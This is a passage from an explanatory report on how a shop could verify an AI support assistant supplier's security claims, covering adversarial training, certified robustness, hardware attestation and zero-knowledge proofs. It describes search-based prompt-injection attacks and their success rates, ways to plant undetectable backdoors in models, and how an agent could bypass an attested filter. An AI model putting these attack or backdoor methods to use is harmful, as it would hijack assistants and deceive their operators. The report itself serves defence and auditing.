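The entry also has to name the attack and give the number and size of its steps. John and Behmanush attacked the same network with a second method, which takes many small steps instead of one, and the network's accuracy never fell below 69.62%. Repeated steps normally make this kind of attack stronger, so the unexpectedly high accuracy suggests that their settings for the second method were weak. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares models trained with the two methods. For the three smaller values of ε, the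 robustness of models trained with the single-step attack was within one percentage point of that of models trained with the multi-step attack, but at the largest value they were 3.2 points less robust.

Training a model to resist one kind of change may not help it resist another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), models trained on blurred images got better at recognising blurred images but not images with other kinds of corruption. The paper calls these models adversarially trained, although blurring an image does not involve searching for the most harmful change.

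### There is no ε for an email

An attacker can't add 0.01 to a word, and counting changed words is a poor measure of how much a text has been altered. Inserting "not" into an email can reverse its meaning, while adding 300 words of pleasantries may leave it unchanged. Developers of language models have no agreed equivalent of ε, but they can still describe the rest of the formula, as this comparison with made-up figures shows.

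| Part of the formula | Image classifier | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel | Emails, chat messages and order notes |
| Limit on the change | 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel | No agreed measure, though the company can give a maximum length |
| Search for the worst case | 10 small steps per image | 240 attempts per example by a second model |
| What the loss penalises | A wrong label | Following the injected instruction |

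In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on attacks found by search. They took ordinary tasks that included data, such as a range of numbers, and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. In each round, a second language model proposed eight versions of the injected text, the model in training responded to each, and a third model scored how far each response followed the injected instruction. The highest-scoring version went into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the team trained the model on the strongest version, together with the response it should have given and the one the attacker wanted. They then attacked the updated model using the next batch of tasks. The training took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips for a model with 8 billion parameters.

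The team also tried a method that uses less compute. They saved the injections they had found and used them to train a model with 27 billion parameters, without attacking that model during training. Meta-SecAlign's method uses even less compute, because it inserts the injected instructions with a fixed template and never searches for better wording. A supplier could describe any of the three methods as adversarial robustness training.

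The results differ greatly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Attack | No defensive training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive, evolving wording, up to 800 attempts | 100.0% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Adaptive, branching search, up to 800 attempts | 100.0% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
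| Adaptive, specially trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would conclude that the two training methods were about equally good. Complete records of Meta-SecAlign's training would not have corrected this mistake, because the training did take place and the weakness appeared only when someone attacked the trained model with more effort. *LocalAlign* (2026), which presents another defence, also describes earlier training-based defences as generalising poorly to unfamiliar attacks.

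Adversarial training accounts for only part of SecPO's advantage. Chen and colleagues also replaced the loss function, because the old one kept the model close to its original, vulnerable behaviour. They report that adversarial training cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. They also tested with attack methods not used in training. But Meta-SecAlign looked strong until better attacks appeared, and the same could happen to SecPO.

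SecPO also trains a model to ignore instructions only in text that the surrounding software has marked as untrusted, a limit that a shop could easily miss. Attacks by the user are outside its scope. If the support company marks emails as untrusted but passes chat messages to the model as the user's own instructions, a thief can attack through the chat window. The company's claim about training should therefore name the channels the training covers, as its claim about the filter does.

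### What developers report

OpenAI says it built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August update. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against the version called Sol. When the instructions were hidden in material that the model retrieved, the average success rate was between 2.94% and 3.77% for the three versions of GPT-5.6. The 0.05% rate is impressive, but it is much weaker evidence about a human attacker with different ideas, because GPT-Red also supplied the training examples.

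Google DeepMind also trains its models on attacks that have succeeded against them, according to SecurityWeek. Its researchers found that this training worked better when combined with a simple instruction warning the model not to reveal private information than either defence did alone. Testing both together would therefore make the training look more effective than it was.

Anthropic's results show how large this effect can be. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Only the 31.5% rate measures the model's own resistance. Without safeguards, the rates for two other Claude models were 50.7% and 5.9%, but those models differ in many ways, so the difference can't be attributed to training against injections. The support company's claim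 that its model followed 31% of injected instructions before the training and 8% afterwards is more informative, if nothing else changed between the two tests.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks that the leading developers' training makes prompt injection much harder. But he advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

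### A bill of materials signed during training

To support its claim that it trained the model to resist attack, the company could show an assessor its attack files, training code, settings and logs. Detailed logs of adversarial training would show, for each stage, which attacks the developers tried and how many succeeded against the weights at that point. But the company keeps these files itself and could have written them after training.

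Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a platform that records the training as it happens. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records four kinds of information:

- **Inputs:** the dataset and starting model.
- **Settings:** for example, the framework, the batch size and the number of passes through the data (epochs).
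- **Environment:** the container image and the computing resources used.
- **Outputs:** the trained model, its performance measurements and the logs.

It computes SHA-256 hashes of the files and puts them in a signed record of the training step. It then produces and signs a CycloneDX bill of materials. The signing key belongs to the platform, so a developer can't alter the record later without being noticed.

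Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. It supports only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) from tables and images, using the TensorFlow framework. Training took from 13 seconds for 5 epochs to 231 seconds for 100, and producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds each time. The platform detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it recorded. The recording itself added little time, but the jobs were tiny compared with training a modern language model, and the team describes the platform as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

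AIBoMGen currently can't distinguish adversarial training from ordinary training in most respects. Adversarial training needs code that repeatedly attacks the model as its weights change, and developers can't run their own code on the platform. They could prepare attacked images in advance and upload them as a dataset, but the resulting record would look like that of any other training job, with a hash, some settings and a trained model. The platform checks a dataset's structure, but not its quality or the intention behind it.

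An assessor who had the files as well as the record could use the hashes to confirm that these were the images and starting model used in the job, then run the model on the images. If it misread most of them but read the unaltered originals correctly, the images were probably attacks on that model. The platform's operators could also add an approved workflow for adversarial training, with recorded settings including ε and the attack method. The signed record would then directly support the process claim.

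Restricting developers to approved workflows makes the record trustworthy, but it would be a serious obstacle for a company that writes its own training software. Hardware protection might allow more freedom, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding it later. Another option is to publish the code, weights and training data, including the injections, as Chen and colleagues did for SecPO, so that a sceptic can repeat the training. Their cheaper run took seven hours on eight H200 chips, which a large customer could afford. A supplier that regards its attack collection as a trade secret is unlikely to publish it.

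### Measured and certified robustness

The claim about the result of training needs different evidence. Most developers measure robustness by attacking the model. If an attack fools an image classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, at least 400 are vulnerable, but a better attack might fool it on 700. Certificates can set an upper limit, because each one proves that no attack within a stated size can change the model's answer on a particular image. If the classifier labels 450 of the 1,000 images correctly and has a certificate for each, attacks of that size can fool it on at most 550.

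One way to obtain a certificate is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019. The tester makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the final answer. If *p* is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, the certified radius is

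R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

This guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every altered version of the image within a distance of 1.16. To find the distance, the tester squares the change to each pixel value, adds the squares and takes the square root. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change any one of them by any amount (a distance of at most 1), or all of them by about 0.02, without changing the answer. Changing two values from 0 to 1 gives a distance of about 1.41, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

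The bound of 0.99 comes from a sample. If a few trial runs identify the likely label and 688 further noisy copies all get that label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99. So a certificate for one image takes hundreds of runs of the classifier. It is valid only if the supplier also uses the smoothed version in practice. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. The certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, because a classifier that reliably mistakes a cat for a dog can still have a large certified radius around that image.

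None of this carries over simply to prompts. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, and a tester could add noise to those, but an attacker who inserts a paragraph adds new numbers rather than slightly changing existing ones. A small change to a prompt should also sometimes change the answer. An email that says the parcel arrived "undamaged" differs by two letters from one that says "damaged", and the shop's refund rule treats them differently. The method also relies on counting identical labels, but the assistant writes long replies and calls other software.

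The company's filter does give a yes or no, so a tester could instead smooth it by deleting random words from copies of each email and taking a majority vote of the filter's answers. That might yield a guarantee against changes to a few words, but it would offer little protection against an attacker who can write the whole email.

### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

A supplier might also plant a weakness deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor, and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, the company can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee its approval. The paper describes two ways to plant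 a backdoor.

The first method works with any classifier. The dishonest company adds a routine that checks whether part of the application is a valid digital signature of the rest, and if so, overrides the normal answer. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to trigger it. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The method is not designed to hide the routine from someone who can read the model's code.

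The second is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and training data, but it works only for two types of network with a single hidden layer. The company draws the random numbers these networks start from using a subtly different distribution that contains its key. For one type, detecting the difference is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is as hard as finding a planted clique, a fully interconnected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm solves these problems.

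Suppose an adversarial training method always produces a robust classifier. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest supplier can produce a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test could tell the two classifiers apart, because a test that did so would also detect the backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

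Proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure would not rule out the second kind of backdoor, because the supplier can plant it just by tampering with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself or get proof that they were truly random. A platform like AIBoMGen could generate them for the developer. But this helps only when the customer specifies the training method and rents the computing power, so it doesn't help a shop that buys a finished assistant because it lacks the expertise to specify one.

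Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. That backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no special power. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, and it works in networks with many layers. No test can reliably distinguish a model with this backdoor from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power, and using the backdoor without the key would require breaking standard cryptographic assumptions.

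Their construction works only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the other layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is the opposite of what a usual attack does. A 2024 extension of the earlier results covers some language models, but it relies on a form of cryptographic scrambling that is far too slow for practical use.

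An outsider who can only corrupt the training data has less power than a dishonest developer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Finding those examples may still be difficult if triggers are rare.

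A defender may even be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives proofs for cases where the correct answers follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Under such a rule, the answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for several others. The defender can therefore question the model about random inputs and work out the answer for the attacker's input without submitting it. Whether an email contains a malicious instruction is unlikely to follow any rule of this kind.

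Randomized smoothing isn't a reliable defence against a malicious developer. It uses the model's answers to inputs near the chosen one, and the developer can corrupt all of those answers, which would make the smoothed answer stable but wrong.

These results mean that a test report showing that certain attacks failed can't rule out a weakness the supplier planted, so the shop still has to consider who trained the model. They don't suggest that backdoors are common in commercial models, and the strongest results don't cover the kind of model the support assistant uses.

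### Fine-tuning can undo the training

Even if the developer is honest, its results may not apply to the model the shop ends up using. Suppose the support company rents a base model with well-documented resistance to prompt injection, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on security reports so that it can answer technical questions.

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) tested this kind of change by fine-tuning seven language models on a cybersecurity dataset that included imitation malicious material. It scored each model's security against prompt injection before and after fine-tuning, with higher scores being better.

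| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score before fine-tuning and the worst afterwards. A company that chose its base model by the earlier score and then fine-tuned it would have ended up with the least secure product.

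Fine-tuning on ordinary customer emails might do less damage than fine-tuning on imitation malware, but *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) warns that even data with no openly harmful content can shift a model away from its safe behaviour. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten deliberately harmful examples led to attack success rates above 90%. The models kept their general abilities, so a company that checked only the quality of its assistant's replies would have missed the change. Those experiments concerned refusals of harmful requests, which is related to resisting prompt injection but not the same.

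Image classifiers can lose robustness in a similar way. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers shrank an adversarially trained classifier by removing parts of it, then fine-tuned what remained. The classifier's robustness fell much faster than its ordinary accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used attacked images.

A bill of materials can reveal this problem. The G7 elements cover a model's lineage, as Morgan Lewis notes, so the company can list both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Each has its own weights and therefore its own hash. If the hash in the robustness claim belongs to the base model, the shop knows that the claim doesn't cover the fine-tuned model, and it can ask the company to repeat the tests on that model.

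## Can hardware or cryptography prove that a listed control is running?

The testing firm's record describes the system it tested on 1 December. If the company switches the filter off the next day, the shop will see only that the assistant still answers emails. The company can offer its logs as proof that the filter is on, but it writes those logs itself. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, logs are what businesses can show an auditor today. Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for other companies, doesn't log requests until the customer turns logging on.

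A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence that is harder to fake. A TEE is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware or cloud platform signs a statement that identifies the program running in that area.

### How remote attestation works

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use remote attestation to prove that an AI agent's reply went through a particular filter. If the support company adopted their method, it would work like this:

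1. The company publishes the code of a program called a wrapper, which contains the filter and its settings. All text going to or from the assistant has to pass through the wrapper.
2. The company loads the wrapper into a TEE, and the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement (*m*). Only then does the company load the private parts of the assistant, such as its hidden instructions.
3. A customer's email (*x*) arrives. The wrapper applies the filter, runs the assistant and obtains a reply (*r*).
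4. The wrapper computes a hash of the email and the reply together, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
5. The platform signs a document containing *m* and *d*, using a key that the company can't access.
6. The shop checks the signature with the platform's public key. It computes the measurement of the published code and compares it with *m*, then hashes its own copies of the email and reply and compares the result with *d*.

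*m* no longer matches if the company changes one line of the filter, and *d* no longer matches if it edits the reply afterwards. The company also can't get a signature for a reply produced elsewhere without the filter, because the published code computes *d* only for replies that have been through the wrapper. The shop doesn't need to see the assistant's hidden instructions, since the measurement doesn't cover them.

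The company could save a signed document from a day when the filter was on and reuse it later with the same reply, because many customers send identical emails, such as "Where is my parcel?" To prevent this, the shop can send a new random number with each email and require the wrapper to include it in the signed data. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of challenge to detect old attestations.

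### A filter in Amazon's cloud

Jin and colleagues tested their method with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5.1 as the main model. They used Nitro Enclaves, the TEE of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent could reach its model only through a small server inside the TEE, which applied the filter to inputs, tool calls and outputs. One filter used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and the other used Loki, a program that looks up factual claims on the web. Neither filter is designed to detect prompt injection, but the attestation would work the same way for one that is.

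The team then tampered with the system, changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials show that the team implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but they did not include attempts to break into the TEE.

The TEE made everything slower, mainly because of encryption and the extra network steps.

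| Task | Ordinary server | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the reply, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing the reply, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. A customer waiting for an email would not notice any of these delays.

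The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, because a Nitro Enclave has to hold all of the filter's software in memory. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50, which a company that answers thousands of emails a day could easily afford.

The filter's accuracy is a bigger problem. On a set of real chatbot messages, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. The attestation is still valid when the filter wrongly lets a message through, so Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

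### What the shop still has to trust

The shop can compute the expected measurement only if the filter is public. A dishonest developer can then study the filter and design an agent that misleads users despite it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives valid proofs along with false advice. They recommend that users ask for proofs of well-regarded open-source filters, and that researchers and developers decide together which filters deserve that reputation.

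Publishing the filter would also expose the support company's threshold, which it has good reason to hide from attackers. Instead, an outside assessor could inspect the code in confidence, compute its measurement and tell the shop that this measurement belongs to a filter that screens emails, chat messages and order notes. The framework of Chantasantitam and colleagues allows a trusted authority to supply the expected values in this way. The shop would have to trust the assessor's reading of the code, but it could still check every reply itself.

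Attestation also covers only what runs inside the TEE. In the experiments, the program in the TEE called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service. The attestation therefore proved that the program sent the message to that service and acted on the answer, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the answer. The program can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user must decide whether to trust it. The support company's filter is a small language model, so it may be practical to run the whole filter inside the TEE.

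A flaw in the wrapper can undo the guarantee too. The platform measures the wrapper before the company loads its private agent, so the measurement doesn't show what the agent contains. If the agent can run its own commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions, not executable code, from the developer after the measurement.

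They also built a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask the agent for an attestation during a chat. Its signed data covered the agent's reply but not the user's message. That would be a serious gap for the shop, because an injected instruction arrives in the email, and the shop needs to know that the filter checked that email.

A hash of the reply isn't enough for an assistant that can pay refunds, either, because a hijacked assistant may not mention the payment in its reply. The wrapper would also have to include tool calls in the signed data, and the shop's payment software could refuse any refund request without a valid attestation. That check would also stop the company from sending some emails to a second copy of the assistant outside the TEE, at least where money is involved.

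Finally, the shop has to trust whoever makes the TEE. Jin and colleagues trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. They see this as an advantage, since a developer who already uses AWS doesn't need to bring in another organisation. But *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a leaked signing key can compromise attestation, and cites Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted keys from Intel's SGX, an older TEE. The measurements usually cover the platform's firmware too, so users can reject attestations from versions with known flaws.

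Physical access is another weakness. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their security analysis, and according to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated ones from its guarantee for the H100, a chip widely used for AI. This matters most if the company runs the assistant on its own servers, because it then has both a motive to cheat and physical access to the machine. The shop should prefer a supplier that rents its TEE from a large cloud provider, which has little to gain from helping one customer fake a filter.

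### Proving a test result or a training run

The same hardware can support other claims about a model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses it to prove test results, and work by Duddu et al. and Chantasantitam et al. also covers training.

| Work | What a valid attestation shows | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | This reply came from a model that got this score in this test | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
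| Duddu and colleagues | This classifier was trained on this dataset, or reached this accuracy | 14.7 million parameters |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | This language model was fine-tuned on this dataset, got this score, or wrote this reply | 8 billion parameters |

An attestable audit would let the shop's testing firm keep its attacks secret from the company while the company keeps its model secret from the firm. Both send encrypted files to a TEE, which decrypts them, runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The result goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the one in the log and attaches the score to each signed reply. The company then can't invent a score or secretly switch to a different model.

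Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, without a graphics chip (GPU). The model produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, so a 200-token reply would take almost two minutes instead of about one second. Each token also cost about 48 times as much. The 21.7-fold increase they highlight compares ordinary processors with the GPU and leaves out the extra cost of the TEE. They expect the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold with GPUs that support TEEs.

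Memory limits also forced the team to compress the model. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The team suggests that a provider could test a compressed model and offer the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. The gap in scores is a reason for caution, because compression might also change how well a model resists attacks.

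Duddu and colleagues designed a way to attest a classifier's robustness. The TEE alters the test examples to attack the model, keeping each change within a stated limit ε, and then measures the model's accuracy on them. If the attack is weak, the attested score will be genuine but will overstate the model's robustness. The team says that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct.

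For large language models, the training data is often too big for the TEE's memory and stays on an ordinary disk. The company could hash the real dataset and then swap some of the records before the training program reads them. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each record at the moment of use, together with its position in the dataset. They multiply the hashes:

H(D) = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

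Here *dᵢ* is a record, *i* is its position and *q* is a large prime number. Training programs usually read records in random order, but the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. If someone changes a record or moves it to another position, the product changes.

Their measurements added little to training time. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 took 261.7 minutes with them and 258.1 without, but both runs were inside a TEE, so the comparison omits any slowdown from the TEE itself. Attesting a few separate answers took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, because the program had to hash the whole model. The relative increase was smaller for a chat session of 50 questions, which took 256 seconds instead of 227.

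The support company could combine these attestations into a chain. One would show that the model with a given hash came from fine-tuning on a specific collection of attacks, another would show the model's score on the testing firm's test, and a third would show that the same model answered today's email. The hashes would no longer match if the company fine-tuned the model again after the test. Neither team demonstrated adversarial training of a language model, but both designs let developers add scripts for new properties.

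### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that binds the owner to those weights without disclosing them. With each reply, the owner sends a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software, without having to trust a chip maker or cloud provider.

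The drawback is slower computation, although the slowdown has shrunk quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times for the published systems that report a slowdown. The table lists some recent results, which are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token |
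| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.40 seconds per token |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second |

The zkPyTorch figure comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and the DeepProve figure comes from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve runs on a single H100 and needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

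Checking the proofs is practical. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. A shop with 1,000 emails a day could check the proofs for all of them in under six hours, though it would have to download 19 GB of proofs.

The restrictions are a bigger problem. Infobae reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which the assistant's instructions and one long email could exceed. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and it covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* adds that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in a product.

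FlashProve also proves which model wrote a reply, but not that a filter checked the email first. For that, the company would need to prove the filter's own calculation and what the software did with the score. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a single proof that covers an agent's whole run, including the results of its tool calls. Proving a run of a coding assistant took about 100 seconds. A filter is usually much smaller than the main model, so proving its work should take less computation, and the company could keep the filter's weights secret. The shop would then know that the same secret filter had checked every email, but it would need a test result for that filter to know whether it worked well.

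Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation but reveals only a sample for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by the older system zkLLM. The guarantee is weaker because a sample can miss a small alteration.

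Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it calculates them by adding up the times for separate operations on synthetic data. A TEE is the more practical choice for now for verifying a claim about adversarial training.

### Putting the measurement in the bill of materials

An AIBOM can't contain the proofs themselves, because each reply needs a new one. It can contain the value that every proof has to match. CycloneDX lets suppliers attach their own name-and-value pairs to a component, so the company could write:

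```json
{
  "type": "application",
  "name": "filter-wrapper",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "example:tee-platform",
      "value": "AWS Nitro Enclaves" },
    { "name": "example:expected-measurement",
      "value": "7be2..." },
    { "name": "example:signed-data",
      "value": "challenge, email, reply, tool calls" }
  ]
}
```

The property names are invented. When a reply arrives, the shop's software checks the platform's signature, compares the measurement with the one in the AIBOM, and checks the random number and the hashes. If any check fails, it holds the reply and any refund for an employee. The company can also refer to this component in its claim that the filter screens emails, chat messages and order notes. Anyone can check that claim against the published code.

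The shop has to specify which claims each measurement can support. Duddu and colleagues use a list that matches each program's measurement to the kinds of claim it may support. For example, an attestation from a program that tests accuracy can't support a claim about training data. Under a similar rule, the wrapper's attestation would count as evidence that the filter ran, but not that it blocks 94% of attacks.

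Every update to the wrapper changes its measurement, so the company has to issue a new AIBOM before it installs the update, or the shop's software will start rejecting genuine replies. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the company from changing the filter without telling the shop. The shop may need to accept both the old and new measurements for a few days during the change. After that, it should reject the old one, because otherwise the company could keep using a version with a known flaw and still produce valid proofs.

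No product seems to offer this whole arrangement yet, although several offer parts of it. Vandendriessche and colleagues found that most attestation systems for AI don't produce files in standard formats such as CycloneDX or SPDX. Their own platform, AIBoMGen, does, but it covers only training and doesn't use a TEE. Duddu and colleagues' attestations fit the format of model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by dcolley (2026), mentions Tinfoil Modelwrap, a product that ties a model's weights to a TEE's measurement. That link could identify the model but not a filter. Anthropic has researched how to prove that a server is trustworthy, but it aims to protect model weights and users' data.

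CycloneDX can store the measurement, as the example shows, but a second supplier would probably choose different property names. Until suppliers agree on common names, each shop would need custom software for each supplier.

### Which of the four questions can hardware settle?

Hardware can verify whether a filter exists and whether it ran on a particular email, if the filter runs inside the TEE and the shop trusts the platform. This is much stronger evidence than a supplier's word, but it covers only replies that come with a valid attestation, so the shop has to reject the others. For adversarial training, an attestation can show that a model with a certain hash came from a certain training run.

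A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prove that the filter blocked 940 of 1,000 test attacks, which stops the company from inventing the result. But it can't show that the filter will work in practice, because thieves may send attacks unlike those in the test.

A fresh attestation with each reply shows that the company is still running the same filter with the same settings, which no annual inspection could do. But the measurement would still match the AIBOM after attackers had learned to get past the filter, so attestation can't show whether the filter is still effective.

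## Who could check the entries, and how long do they stay valid?

A hardware attestation can show the shop that the listed filter ran on today's email, but a person still has to read the filter's code, choose the attacks for its tests and judge whether the results are good enough. Five kinds of checker could do this work.

| Checker | What it can examine | Who pays | Which questions it can answer |
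|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Everything it runs itself | The supplier | All four, if customers trust the answers |
| The buyer, through the service | Emails in, replies and refunds out | Each buyer | Whether the assistant as a whole works, and still works |
| A paid outside assessor | Whatever the contract allows, such as code, settings and logs | The buyer or the supplier | Existence, use and effectiveness, on the day of the assessment |
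| A certification body | Whatever its scheme requires | Usually the supplier | Existence and use; effectiveness only if the scheme includes tests |
| A regulator | Documents, and more if the law allows | The public | Potentially all four, but for few products |

The shop's own tests are independent and easy to repeat, but they can't show which control stopped an attack. The shop should also get written permission before it attacks a live service. An assessor with access to the company's systems can compare the running filter's hash with the AIBOM, search the logs for emails that never received a score, and repeat the attacks with the filter switched off.

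Suppose an assessment with that kind of access costs €30,000. If 100 shops each pay for one, they spend €3 million to learn much the same thing. If the company pays once and shows all of them the certificate, the cost is €300 per shop. But the company is then the certifier's client, and nobody has examined the translation service that the shop in Warsaw added.

### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is the scheme closest to what the shop needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC plans to combine insurance, audits and certification.

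In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission reproduces the requirements of the AIUC-1 standard. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess a supplier's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The standard requires adversarial testing, including prompt injection, at least every three months. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC-1 certification therefore involves testing controls as well as reviewing documents.

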